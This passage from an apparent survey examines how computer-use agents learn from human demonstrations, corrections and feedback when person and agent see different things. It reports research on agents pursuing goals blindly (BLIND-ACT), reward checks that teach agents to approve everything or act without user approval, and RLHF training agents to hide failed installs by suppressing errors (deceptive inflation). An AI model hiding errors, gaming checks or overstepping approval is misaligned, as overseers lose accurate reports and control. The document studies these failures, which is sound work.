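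She can also edit the skill in a minute when her work changes, whereas a neural network might need retraining. *UI-Mate*'s app stores the user's edits separately from the model's text, so later revisions by the model don't overwrite them.

How much this helps depends on how carefully people read. The restaurant skill is more than 800 words long, for a task that took the demonstrator under three minutes. A busy employee may save a skill that long after reading the first few lines, particularly if the steps look right, and could miss a false reason among many accurate instructions.

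Missing reasons are harder to notice than false ones. If the skill says "attach the receipt", the employee may not notice that it leaves out "as a PDF", because that is obvious to her. The problem grows when she shares the skill with others, as Anthropic's feature allows. A new colleague can't tell which steps the company requires and which are only her habits, and may follow all of them.

The agent may also not follow the skill. Work2Skill presents skills as advice, which the agent should adapt to the current screen and override if the user's request conflicts with it. This is sensible when a menu has changed, but it means correcting the text doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the correction. The clerk would still need to watch how the agent handles a few disputed invoices.

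No test described here measures how many mistakes people find in skills made from their own recordings. The results in *Work2Skill* come from unedited model-written skills, so corrections by the demonstrators could have raised the scores further. An experimenter could measure this by asking each demonstrator to mark every instruction as a rule, a preference or an accident before the agent uses the skill. This would take a few minutes and record a distinction that clicks alone can't show.

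## Correcting the agent while it works

A person can also correct the agent while it works, by labelling its behaviour, overriding it or answering questions about it. This is called interactive correction. If the clerk sees the agent about to approve a disputed invoice, she can stop it, even if her recordings contain no similar case. The approach is best known from robotics, where a teacher corrects a robot's mistakes as they happen, as Welte and Rayyes (2025) explain in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*.

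Corrections differ in who starts them and in what the agent receives.

| Form of correction | Who starts it | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Label, as in DAgger | The training program, in each situation the agent reaches | The action the expert would have taken |
| Takeover | The person, when she sees trouble | Her actions until she returns control |
| Request for help | The agent, when it measures high risk or doubt | Her actions from that point |
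| Clarifying question | The agent, when something is missing or unclear | A fact or a preference |

If an invoice is disputed, the agent would learn to "hold" it from a label, a takeover or a request for help. If the agent asked a question instead, the person could answer "we're in dispute with this supplier", which also applies to the supplier's next four invoices.

The phone agent in *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) has two separate actions for involving the user. With one, it asks a question when an instruction has several possible meanings. With the other, it hands back control before a payment, a deletion or anything else it has no right to decide. It learns when to use each through supervised training.

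### Human takeover

DAgger asks the expert to say what she would do while the learner is partly or wholly in control. For a driver, this can mean turning a wheel that doesn't respond. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that people give worse labels under these conditions. In their method, the learner drives until the human judges the situation unsafe. She takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. Only her actions during takeovers join the training data. At each moment,

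action = g(x) × π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) × π_N(o)

where π_H is the human's policy and π_N is the learner's. The switch g equals 1 while she is in control and 0 otherwise. The human responds to the full situation x, while the learner has only its observation o. Kelly and colleagues write the two separately because people have sources of information that the learner lacks.

The researchers compared three ways of improving a policy that had already learned from 10,000 recorded actions. In tests with a real car and simulated obstacles, the policy trained on more ordinary demonstrations left the road six times and had one collision. The DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, and the policy trained on takeovers did neither. They warn that they had too little data from the real car to draw firm conclusions.

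They also trained several networks at once and used the disagreement between them to measure doubt. In simulation, the collision rate was 12 times lower when the car started in a low-doubt situation than in a high-doubt one. But this measure would probably miss the clerk's problem. Ten networks trained on her recordings would all give a large invoice a 40% chance of a hold, so they would agree closely even though none could detect whether the supplier was in dispute. Disagreement is better at detecting unfamiliar situations, such as a new type of form.

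Keeping only the takeovers can also distort how often each action appears in the training data. Suppose the agent has learned from the clerk's recordings, in which she held 80 of 200 large invoices, and it approves every large invoice because approval is more common. In the next batch of the same size and mix, she takes over to hold the 80 disputed large invoices. The data now contain 160 holds among 280 large invoices, or 57%, so the retrained agent holds them all. In the following batch, she takes over to approve the 120 undisputed ones. The share of holds falls back to 40%, and the agent goes back to approving every large invoice. All her corrections were right, but the agent keeps switching between two bad rules because it can't see the disputes she was responding to.

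Takeover also requires constant attention. Kelly and colleagues say their method doesn't suit tasks where the expert can't quickly recognise danger and react. An agent can approve a payment with one click, so the clerk would have to check every invoice before the agent acts, which is most of the work she wanted to hand over.

### A limited budget for teaching

An agent that asks for help can save some of this attention. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) describes a method for deciding when a robot should ask, based on how new and how risky the situation is, within a set budget of interventions. *When and What to Teach* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies a budget to web agents. The student is a small language model with 3 billion parameters, and the teacher is OpenAI's GPT-4o. The student works through a fixed series of tasks, and when it fails one, the system decides whether to have the teacher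 attempt the same task.

The decision depends on whether the teacher is likely to succeed. The system looks up similar tasks that the student failed earlier and for which it called the teacher, and estimates

chance of success = Σ yᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if the teacher succeeded on task i and 0 if not, and wᵢ is larger for more similar tasks. For example, suppose three earlier tasks have weights 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the teacher solved only the second. The estimate is 0.6 ÷ 2.0, or 30%. On MiniWoB, a collection of short browser tasks, the system calls the teacher only if the estimate is at least 35%, so it would skip this one. It always calls if it has too few similar cases to judge.

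If the teacher succeeds, the system keeps the actions from the teacher's run that the student was least likely to take, and the actions from the student's failed run that the student is most likely to repeat. It keeps up to three steps from each run on MiniWoB and four on TimeWarp, which has longer tasks. Training then makes the teacher's steps more likely relative to the student's. In one task, the student had to enter an item that begins with "Gua" and ends with "uam". The system kept the steps where the teacher opened the list of suggestions and edited "Guam" into "Guaguam", but dropped the final click on "submit", which the student was already likely to take.

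The researchers tested this selection with two standard training methods, DPO and SimPO. The table shows averages over repeated runs and reports computation in quadrillions of operations.

| Tasks and training | Solved at first attempt | Calls to teacher | Student's training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DPO, everything kept | 37.5 of 125 | 87 | 16.7 |
| MiniWoB, DPO, selected | 40.5 of 125 | 65 | 8.5 |
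| MiniWoB, SimPO, everything kept | 44.5 of 125 | 76.5 | 10.9 |
| MiniWoB, SimPO, selected | 40.5 of 125 | 63.5 | 5.9 |
| TimeWarp, DPO, everything kept | 41 of 150 | 105 | 60.3 |
| TimeWarp, DPO, selected | 39 of 150 | 76.5 | 20.4 |
| TimeWarp, SimPO, everything kept | 50 of 150 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
| TimeWarp, SimPO, selected | 46 of 150 | 77 | 19.9 |

Without any teaching, the student solved 30 MiniWoB tasks and 14 TimeWarp tasks. Selection reduced teacher calls by 22.6% on average and training computation by 52.1%. With selection, the student solved about four fewer tasks on each benchmark when trained with SimPO, while the results with DPO changed little.

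The teacher saw the same pages as the student, so the study doesn't test hidden context. With the clerk as teacher, both selection rules could work badly. She nearly always knows the right answer, so the system would keep calling her whether or not the student could learn from what she did. The actions to which the student assigns the lowest probability would include her holds on small invoices, at 2.5%, so training would concentrate on the decisions that are hardest to predict from the screen.

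### Teachers who already know the answer

Even with unlimited corrections, a teacher who knows the answer has no reason to show how to find it. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a set of doors. In the four-door version, the first door needs a long code, which is always the same, and gives a reward of 1. The other three open without a code. One of them, chosen at random each time, gives a reward of 2, and the other two give −2.

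The teacher knows which door has the reward of 2 and opens it at once. A student who doesn't know can only learn that the teacher opens each of the three free doors a third of the time. If it copies those frequencies, its average reward is

(2 − 2 − 2) / 3 ≈ −0.67

The student should have learned the code and taken the reward of 1 every time. But the teacher never uses the code, so the student has no example of the best action for an agent in its position.

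Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the teacher's policy and the student's the imitation gap. They prove that, if the student can represent any policy based on its own observations, perfect imitation gives

π_student(a | o) = E[π_teacher(a | s) | o]

This is the teacher's policy averaged over all the situations s that look the same to the student. If the teacher never searches in those situations, the student's chance of searching is zero.

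In their second example, an agent stands in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher can see the goal and walks straight to it. The student sees only nearby squares, so it should walk to one end, look, and turn back if the goal isn't there. But in the training examples where the student hasn't yet seen an end, the teacher goes left half the time and right half the time, so the student learns to wander at random.

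Suppose the corridor extends ten squares each way and the student can see one square ahead. The teacher needs 10 steps. On average, a student that searches sensibly needs 19, and one that copies the teacher needs 91. DAgger wouldn't help, because the teacher's labels in the squares the student reaches would still be half left and half right.

The clerk's corrections could fail in the same way. Suppose her company lists disputed suppliers on a page that the agent can open. The agent could then get every invoice right, but the clerk remembers her phone calls and never opens the page. Whether she labels the agent's decisions or takes over, her corrections never show the agent that it should check the list.

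She could instead open the list before each decision, correcting the agent as though she had never had the calls. Results from a two-dimensional version of the corridor support this approach. Weihs and colleagues trained students there with teachers who could see different distances. The students did nearly as well as possible when the teacher saw only as far as they did, but much worse when the teacher saw even slightly further. A colleague who wasn't on the calls might therefore be a better teacher than the clerk, since he would have to look things up.

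### Combining the teacher with rewards

Weihs and colleagues propose a method called ADVISOR, in which the student imitates the teacher only where it can predict her from its own observations. Elsewhere it learns from rewards. A second policy, trained only by imitation, measures how predictable the teacher is. The training loss for each situation is

w × imitation loss + (1 − w) × reward loss, with w = exp(−αd)

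where d is the distance between the teacher's choice and the second policy's prediction, and α controls how quickly imitation fades. If the teacher always takes one definite action and the second policy gives that action probability p, the weight becomes w = p^α.

With α = 4, the weight on imitation would be 0.90 when the clerk approves a small invoice, since the second policy gives that action a 97.5% chance. When she holds a large invoice, the policy gives that action a 40% chance, so the weight would be 0.03. The agent would copy her routine approvals and learn from rewards how to handle the large invoices.

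In the experiment with the doors, ADVISOR earned the full reward of 1. Imitation alone earned −0.59, and training on reward alone earned 0 because trial and error almost never finds the code. In a simulated navigation task, ADVISOR reached the goal in 88.2% of trials, compared with 79.0% for reward alone and 76.7% for imitation alone. When the robot had to find a given type of object, ADVISOR succeeded 29.9% of the time, slightly less than the 31.6% for reward alone. Most of the experiments involved navigation, and Weihs and colleagues say that language and interactive robot tasks need further work.

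Another remedy is to change how the teacher behaves. *RAIL* (2026) trains an artificial teacher to act in ways that a student with less information can follow. In two simulated tasks the student matched the teacher perfectly, and in a third it scored 0.98, 0.01 below the teacher. A developer can't retrain a human clerk like this, but the clerk could try to act only on what the agent can see.

Language models that learn from a better-informed copy of themselves face the same gap. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a small model recovered from 77% of failed attempts when it had the reference solution, compared with 37% without it. A student without the solution can again learn only the teacher's average behaviour. *DAPD* (2026) found that such training encourages confident predictions without the information that supports them. It instead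 compares two versions of the model that have both seen a full solution, so the difference between them no longer comes from unequal information.

### Agents that carry on regardless

Requests for help work only if the agent notices that something is missing or wrong. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Just Do It!?*, tested this with BLIND-ACT, a benchmark of 90 desktop tasks, with 30 of each of three types. In the first type, the instruction seems harmless until the agent sees the context, as when it has to post the contents of a file that turns out to contain a threat. Tasks of the second type are ambiguous. In one, the agent has to run "a script" to tidy a folder that contains two scripts, one of which deletes all the files. Tasks of the third type are contradictory or impossible, such as creating a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a 54-gigabyte disk.

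Nine models attempted the tasks. Another model judged whether each agent showed an intention to pursue the goal blindly and whether it carried that intention out. Its judgements agreed with human ones 93.75% of the time on a sample of 48 runs.

| Type of task | Blind intention | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Ambiguity | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible goal | 87.4% | 28.9% |
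| Average | 80.8% | 41.3% |

Averages for individual models ranged from 63.3% for Claude Opus 4 to 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers had refined the tasks in pilot runs until agents reliably showed the behaviour, so these rates don't estimate how often agents would show it in ordinary use.

They also tried two additions to the agents' instructions. One told the agent not to pursue the goal blindly and to consider safety, privacy and feasibility, which reduced the average rate to 65.2%. The other also told it to pause and reflect before every step, which reduced the rate to 61.4%. Claude Opus 4 improved the most with the second addition, from 63.3% to 21.1%. But recognising a problem didn't always change what an agent did. With the first addition, one agent wrote that giving everyone access to confidential files was insecure and suggested a safer setting, then typed the insecure command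 anyway.

BLIND-ACT doesn't show that human demonstrations cause this behaviour. The nine models differ in many ways, and the experiment didn't vary their training data. The models built for computer use had lower rates than the general-purpose models, but their training differed in other respects too, so the gap isn't evidence of what demonstrations do. Shayegani and colleagues leave the causes to future work.

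A later benchmark, *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), found similar behaviour in somewhat newer models. Its 300 tasks have harmless instructions, and the harm comes from the environment or from the result. Most agents produced harmful outcomes in more than 90% of trials. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the rate was 73.0% when it worked alone and 92.7% when it was part of a multi-agent system. The tested agents included OpenCUA, which did learn from human demonstrations, but again the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the demonstrations.

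### Agents that can ask

The agents in BLIND-ACT had no separate action for asking the user a question. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave such an action to nine models from 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Of its 74 web tasks, 38 involve finding information and 36 involve actions such as sending an email or booking a stay.

Another language model plays the user. It receives the full task and one of 44 invented profiles, such as a retired person with little technical experience, and rewrites the task as that person might say it. It may leave out requirements or add conditions. The agent sees only the rewritten task and can ask up to five questions, which the simulated user answers from the full task and the profile.

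Agents met 68.9% of the requirements on average with the original instructions, but only 44.1% with the rewritten requests. All nine models did worse with the rewritten requests. The average for these requests was highest for simulated experts, at 50.4%, and lowest for simulated older adults, at 40.2%.

Li and colleagues looked for the main cause in each of the 1,230 cases where a rewritten request scored lower than the original.

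| Main cause of the lower score | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The agent acted on what the user mentioned but got it wrong | 59.9% |
| The user never mentioned the requirement | 17.1% |
| The agent stopped early because the user had asked it to | 11.2% |
| The agent stopped early on its own | 9.7% |
| The agent ignored a requirement that the user mentioned | 2.1% |

The agents therefore had less trouble here with missing information than with carrying out what the user had said. They also asked few questions (609 in 3,330 runs), and only 24% of these questions were about a requirement the user had left out.

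To test whether more questions would help, Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one before acting. On the rewritten requests, its score went from 43.4% to 42.1%. On action tasks with the original instructions, its score fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated user answered with conditions that weren't in the task. Showing the agent the user's profile didn't restore the lost performance.

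The study also shows why people may fail to correct an agent after it finishes. When simulated users read the agent's reply, they thought 56% of failed action tasks were done. This fell to 27% once they saw what had changed on the website. The clerk would similarly need to see which invoices the agent had approved, since its summary might not include this.

These results depend on how realistic the simulated users are. Li and colleagues cite a comparison on another benchmark in which simulated users were more polite than 451 real people and gave more complete information at the start. Real users may leave out more, which would make good questions more valuable.

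Questions did help in *MemU-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks with missing details. One model completed 13.6% of the tasks without help and 39.0% when it could ask the user for rough clues. A method that searched the user's past activity reached 52.5% and needed fewer extra steps. *iPrefBench* (2026) separates details that an agent could find in the user's history from those that only the user can supply. For example, an agent might find a manager's preferred file name in old folders, but it would have to ask the user about an unrecorded phone call.

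### What outcome checks can and cannot teach

Many developers now train agents by reinforcement learning against a program that checks the result. This can teach an agent to search or ask even if no demonstrator ever did so. Suppose a correct result earns a reward of 1, and a question costs c but always leads to the right decision. Asking pays if

1 − c > p

where p is the chance that the agent's best guess passes the check. If the check uses the clerk's true list of disputes, the best guess for a large invoice is "approve", which passes 60% of the time. Asking then pays as long as a question costs less than 0.4. For a small invoice, the guess passes 97.5% of the time, so a question would have to cost less than 0.025.

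If the program checks only that every invoice has been processed, an agent that approves them all always passes. Then p = 1, and asking a question reduces the reward even if the penalty for asking is very small. Training would teach the agent to approve everything without asking, and it would appear to be improving because its score would rise.

Similarly, a check can accept lucky guesses. *EgoUseBench* (2026) gives agents images from the user's point of view and asks them to choose the right item on a website. The model Terra finished with the right item in 23 of 28 tasks designed to require clarification, but in 20 of those 23 it had no way to tell which item the user meant when it chose. A reward based on the final item would treat these guesses the same as informed choices. Over many varied tasks, wrong guesses would lose reward, which would make asking worthwhile, but an agent trained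 repeatedly on the same tasks could learn the answers instead.

A check can also penalise correct behaviour. Li and colleagues found 138 runs of action tasks where the user had asked to review a draft or take the last step personally, and the agent correctly stopped. The original check counted all of these as failures because it required the finished action. Reinforcement learning against that check would encourage the agent to send the email or make the booking without the user's approval.

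Even a check with the right answers can't give the agent information it lacks. If the clerk's agent has no list to open and nobody to ask, rewards can only teach it which guess to make. A severe penalty for paying disputed invoices would lead it to hold all 200 large invoices, 120 of them unnecessarily. If a list exists but the agent's starting policy never opens it, training may never discover that opening it helps, just as trial and error failed to find the code in the experiment with the doors.

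Developers can also reward an agent's questions directly. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gave an agent feedback on every question it asked. The agent then asked more of the questions it needed and fewer unnecessary ones, and it solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in software engineering, and vice versa.

*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) had less success with a bonus for questions that repaired a misunderstanding. The bonus added a useful training signal in only 2% to 7% of groups of attempts, and success on new tasks didn't change. The trained agent already asked in 76% of cases where an identifier was missing. The paper concludes that the agent's main difficulty was knowing which requirement was still open.

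Rewarding an agent for good questions therefore requires someone to identify the gaps in the training tasks. For the clerk's work, a developer would need her help to mark the invoices that show too little on the screen for the agent to decide how to handle them.

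## Inferring what a person wants when person and agent see different things

If an agent knew what the clerk wanted, and not just what she clicked, it could work out when to ask her a question. Reward inference tries to estimate what a person values from their actions or judgements. When the evidence is recorded behaviour, researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning, because it works backwards from behaviour to a reward. A correctly inferred reward would also stay useful for longer than a copied habit, because the clerk will still want to hold disputed invoices when the current disputes are over and new ones have begun.

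### Indifferent, careless or certain

Any such inference needs an assumption about how people turn their values into actions. The usual one is that they choose better options exponentially more often:

P(a | s) = exp(β r(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β r(s, a′))

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is zero, she chooses at random. For a choice between holding and approving, rearranging the formula gives

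r(hold) − r(approve) = (1/β) × ln(P(hold) / P(approve))

Suppose a learner sets β to 1 and assumes that the clerk saw only what was on the screen. She held 40% of large invoices, so the learner estimates the gap as ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41. A gap of zero would mean no preference, so the learner infers that she was nearly indifferent and leaned slightly towards approval, when in fact she was certain each time.

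With β at 0.1, the same data give a gap of −4.1. The clerk now seems to want large invoices approved but to hold 40% of them by mistake. Only the product of β and the gap affects how often she holds an invoice, so we can't tell from her recordings whether she has a weak preference or a strong one that she applies carelessly.

Suppose we now add a hidden variable for whether the supplier is in dispute. We keep β at 1 and set the gap to +10 for disputed invoices and −10 for the others, so the clerk makes the right choice more than 99.99% of the time. If 40% of large invoices and 2.5% of small ones are in dispute, this model predicts exactly the frequencies in her recordings. The model of a clerk who cares only about the amount predicts the same frequencies, so we can't use her recordings to choose between them.

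The choice affects whether the agent should ask questions. If the reward depends only on the amount, no answer from the clerk would change the best action, so asking has no value. If it depends on disputes, approving a large invoice without asking loses 10 units of reward in 40% of cases, or 4 units on average. The agent should then ask whenever asking reduces the reward by less than 4 units.

Even a learner that allows for a hidden variable could misinterpret it. It might infer that the calls came from suppliers who wanted their payments postponed. This would explain the same clicks, but it would imply that the clerk's goal was to do what suppliers ask. An agent with that goal would pay an inflated invoice as soon as the supplier demanded it.

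Rewards are hard to identify even when nothing is hidden. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a reward with the same value for every action makes any behaviour optimal. It proposes watching the person in several environments that the learner chooses, such as a driver on different kinds of terrain. The clerk could similarly process a pile of large, undisputed invoices. She would approve them all, which would rule out indifference, but whoever prepared the pile would already need to know which invoices were disputed.

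*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies when a reward can be identified from two experts who share it but work in different environments. It also reports a negative result for variables that change independently of the expert's actions. Whether a supplier is in a dispute is one such variable, since clicking "hold" neither starts nor ends a dispute.

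Recording the outcomes might not be enough either. Bareinboim and colleagues constructed an environment in which an action earns an average reward of 0.1 in recordings of another agent but 0.5 when the learner takes it by intervention. The difference arises from a state the learner can't see.

### Measuring how much is missing

The strongest result on inferring rewards from a better-informed demonstrator measures the missing information without trying to recover it. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case much like the clerk's. Doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else, but the dataset omits blood pressure. Conventional methods would conclude that B is better and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time, but an equally plausible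 explanation is that the doctors are always right. Which explanation to prefer depends on whether one trusts the records or the doctors more.

Benac and colleagues trust the doctors. They look for the smallest changes to the reward that would make the recorded actions appear near-optimal:

minimise Σₙ ‖zₙ‖, subject to (total mismatch with the recorded actions) ≤ ζ

where zₙ is the adjustment for recording n and ζ is the mismatch they are willing to accept. The size of an adjustment means nothing if the model can shrink zₙ and multiply its effect to compensate, so they fix how it enters the reward. Each adjustment adds or subtracts reward for particular actions in particular regions of the recorded data.

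Training first uses an ordinary method to find the reward that best explains all the recordings. The program then freezes this reward and fits the adjustments, which can therefore account only for what the reward left unexplained. The penalty counts each adjustment once per recording, so a single hidden fact can explain several decisions without adding to the penalty each time.

They tested this on simulated navigation, where only the expert knew which way to turn. The average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined one turn, 1.1 when one fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts determined two turns. The adjustment grew with the amount of hidden information, not with the number of decisions it affected.

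The other tests used a cancer simulator and records of intensive care patients treated for low blood pressure. The experimenters deliberately withheld some of the data.

| Data available to the learner | Actions matched, shared reward only | Actions matched, with adjustments | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer: all but one measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer: two tissue measurements and time | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
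| Cancer: time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care: all recorded data | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care: time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care: time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

Adding weak predictors hardly changed the adjustment in the intensive-care data, but adding everything in the record cut it by more than half. The rest may reflect things doctors noticed at the bedside that nobody wrote down. It may also reflect doctors' disagreements or mistakes, because the method assumes experts are near-optimal and so counts any inconsistency as missing information.

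The higher match rates don't mean that the method could predict a new patient's treatment. The program fits each recording's adjustment to the actions in that recording, so it has no adjustment for a patient until the doctor has acted.

With one recording per supplier, the method should make large adjustments for the clerk's disputed suppliers and almost none for the rest. A developer would learn which of the clerk's decisions the screen doesn't explain, and could ask her about those. But the method places its adjustments at points in the space of recorded data, and Benac and colleagues warn that this becomes difficult when there are many variables, as there are in a screenshot.

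### Rewards learned from comparisons

People can also show what they value by comparing two attempts at a task. The usual model has the same exponential form, with r(A) and r(B) as the total rewards of the two attempts:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

A program fits the reward function r to many comparisons, and an agent then learns by trial and error to maximise r. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), this process went wrong on three simulated robot tasks, even with 52,326 comparisons and all the relevant information available. A program with a known true reward generated the comparisons, so the experimenters could check the results.

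| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples showed the spoon in front of the patient's face. In these examples, moving the spoon towards the back of the head also brought it closer to the mouth, and the learned reward kept increasing after the spoon had passed the mouth. The robot learned to move the spoon behind the patient's head. The learned reward averaged 277 for this behaviour and 124 for feeding the patient properly.

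*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion, or causal confusion during reward learning. As with cloned policies, accuracy on held-out data is a poor way to detect it. Tien and colleagues found that some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

Another test used a reward model that couldn't see the food, which the preferences depended on. Feeding succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the model could see everything relevant. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth, but it spilled the food.

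A robot with the same restricted view succeeded 99.0% of the time when it trained on the true reward. It could feed someone without seeing the food, and would have needed to see it only to learn from comparisons that food mattered. Some hidden context in office work may also be needed only for learning what a person wants. For example, once someone has told an agent which file format a manager wants, it can use that format without seeing the manager's complaints. The clerk's agent, however, needs to know about disputes both to learn what she values and to act on it.

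### When the judge sees less than the agent

Comparisons also go wrong when the person is the one who lacks information. Developers train chatbots and other language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which relies on people's judgements of what a model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines the case where the person judging sees only part of what the model did.

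In the main example, an agent installs drivers for a graphics card and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. The person sees only a log. The agent can use a command that suppresses error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no entry. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed attempt to install CUDA loses 5 points, or 6 if the agent hides the failure.

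A log that mentions only the drivers has two possible explanations. Either the agent stopped there, for a total of 1, or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the error, for a total of −5. If the person thinks both are equally likely, she values the log at the average, −2.

Lang and colleagues collect such beliefs in a matrix B. Each row is something the person might see, each column is something that might have happened, and each entry is the probability she gives to that explanation. If G is the true value of what happened, ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns a different function, up to a constant:

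G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

where s is what actually happened, O(s) is what she sees of it, and s′ runs over the possible explanations. Training on G_obs rewards the agent for how good its work looks to her. The result holds when each course of events always produces the same log.

The table shows the consequences in two cases. In case 1, CUDA installs successfully 50% of the time, and when the log mentions only the drivers, the person thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. In case 2, CUDA installs successfully 10% of the time, and she puts that chance at 90%.

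| What the agent does after installing the drivers | Case 1: true value | Case 1: as judged | Case 2: true value | Case 2: as judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case 1, the agent should try CUDA and show any error, but hiding errors looks better to the person, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that the agent makes the person overestimate its work by more than the best policy would, and so earns a better judgement. Here she overestimates by 1.5 points on average. In their simulations, agents stopped hiding errors once her suspicion passed 5/6, as the theory predicts.

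In case 2, the agent should stop after installing the drivers because CUDA will probably fail. But stopping looks like a cover-up to such a suspicious person, so the agent tries CUDA anyway and leaves the error visible to prove that it has nothing to hide. This is overjustification, in which the agent lowers the true value, here from 1 to −2.5, to keep her from underestimating it. In a related example, the agent prints a long log that she would prefer not to read, to prove that an installation succeeded.

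Lang and colleagues prove that, in this setting, if a policy looks best without being best, and the truly best policies don't look best, then that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

An obvious remedy is to model the person's beliefs and credit each judgement to what she thought had happened. This helps, but some ambiguity can remain even when the beliefs are exactly right. A change to the true values goes undetected if B averages it to zero for everything she might see. If Γ is the matrix that turns rewards for individual states into values for whole sequences, the undetectable changes are

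ker B ∩ im Γ

that is, those that B maps to zero and that some reward function could produce.

The installation example contains such a change. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and its true value is 11 either way. If the person considers both cases equally likely, values of 1 for success with errors shown and 21 for success with errors suppressed also average 11, so they would produce exactly the same judgements. An agent that learned those values would always suppress errors.

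In four tests with a simulated person, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that modelled the person's beliefs found it in three. That version failed in the fourth because of ambiguity, which was also present in one of the three successes. Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred values.

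### From a judge who sees less to a demonstrator who sees more

The clerk's case is the reverse, since she knew more than the agent can see. The ambiguity carries over, because in both cases a person's behaviour reveals only an average over situations that look alike to the learner or to her. For large invoices, her recordings supply one equation:

0.4 = q × x + (1 − q) × y

Let q be the share of large invoices in dispute, x the chance that the clerk holds a disputed one, and y the chance that she holds an undisputed one. The clerk who is always certain has q = 0.4, x = 1 and y = 0. The indifferent clerk has x = y = 0.4, and q can be anything. A clerk who holds half of the disputed invoices and none of the undisputed ones also fits, if 80% are in dispute.

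The remedy carries over less well to the clerk's case. The learner in *When Your AIs Deceive You* knows what happened and needs only a model of what the person believed about it. For the clerk, a developer would have to model facts that the learner never received. The agent in the installation example also sees everything relevant, so it would act well if it had the right reward. The clerk's agent could know that she wants disputed invoices held and still not know which invoices are disputed.

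Deceptive inflation and overjustification don't apply to recordings, because the agent had no influence over what the clerk saw when she made them. Both become possible once she rates the agent's own work. If she reads only the summary "all invoices processed", she may highly rate a run that paid disputed suppliers. Li and colleagues' simulated users made the same kind of mistake.

### Modelling what people believe

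For real tasks, nobody could write down a probability for every sequence of events that might lie behind a log, and people don't think that way. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose describing beliefs with features, which are higher-level properties that a person cares about. The person's judgement of an observation o is then

G(o) = Σ_ω ε(o, ω) × R(ω)

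where ω runs over the features, ε(o, ω) is how strongly she believes feature ω to be present, and R(ω) is how much she values it.

An early experiment, in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, illustrates the idea. The evaluators watched videos and sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it. A learner that accounted for this mistake could infer that the evaluators meant to approve of grasping, and reward real grasps.

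Whether such a model identifies a person's values depends on what she gets to judge. Suppose the clerk rates daily reports on the agent, deducting 10 points for each disputed invoice it paid and 1 for each undisputed invoice it held. If every report leads her to believe that the agent made equal numbers of both mistakes, her ratings show only that the two penalties add up to 11, so penalties of 1 and 10 would fit just as well. A report with three wrong payments and one unnecessary hold would show which penalties are right, since she would rate it at −31 and the reversed penalties would give −13. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the mixtures of features she believes she is judging can be combined to give every mixture that can occur.

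A developer won't know exactly which features a person has in mind. Lang and Forré show that another set of features can replace hers if a linear formula translates between the two sets in a way that fits her beliefs. They suggest looking for such a set inside large AI models, whose internal representations researchers have begun to translate into concepts that people understand. The work is theoretical, and they leave experiments to others.

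The proposal concerns evaluators with mistaken or incomplete beliefs, so it would help with the clerk's ratings more than with her recordings.

### When both sides have private information

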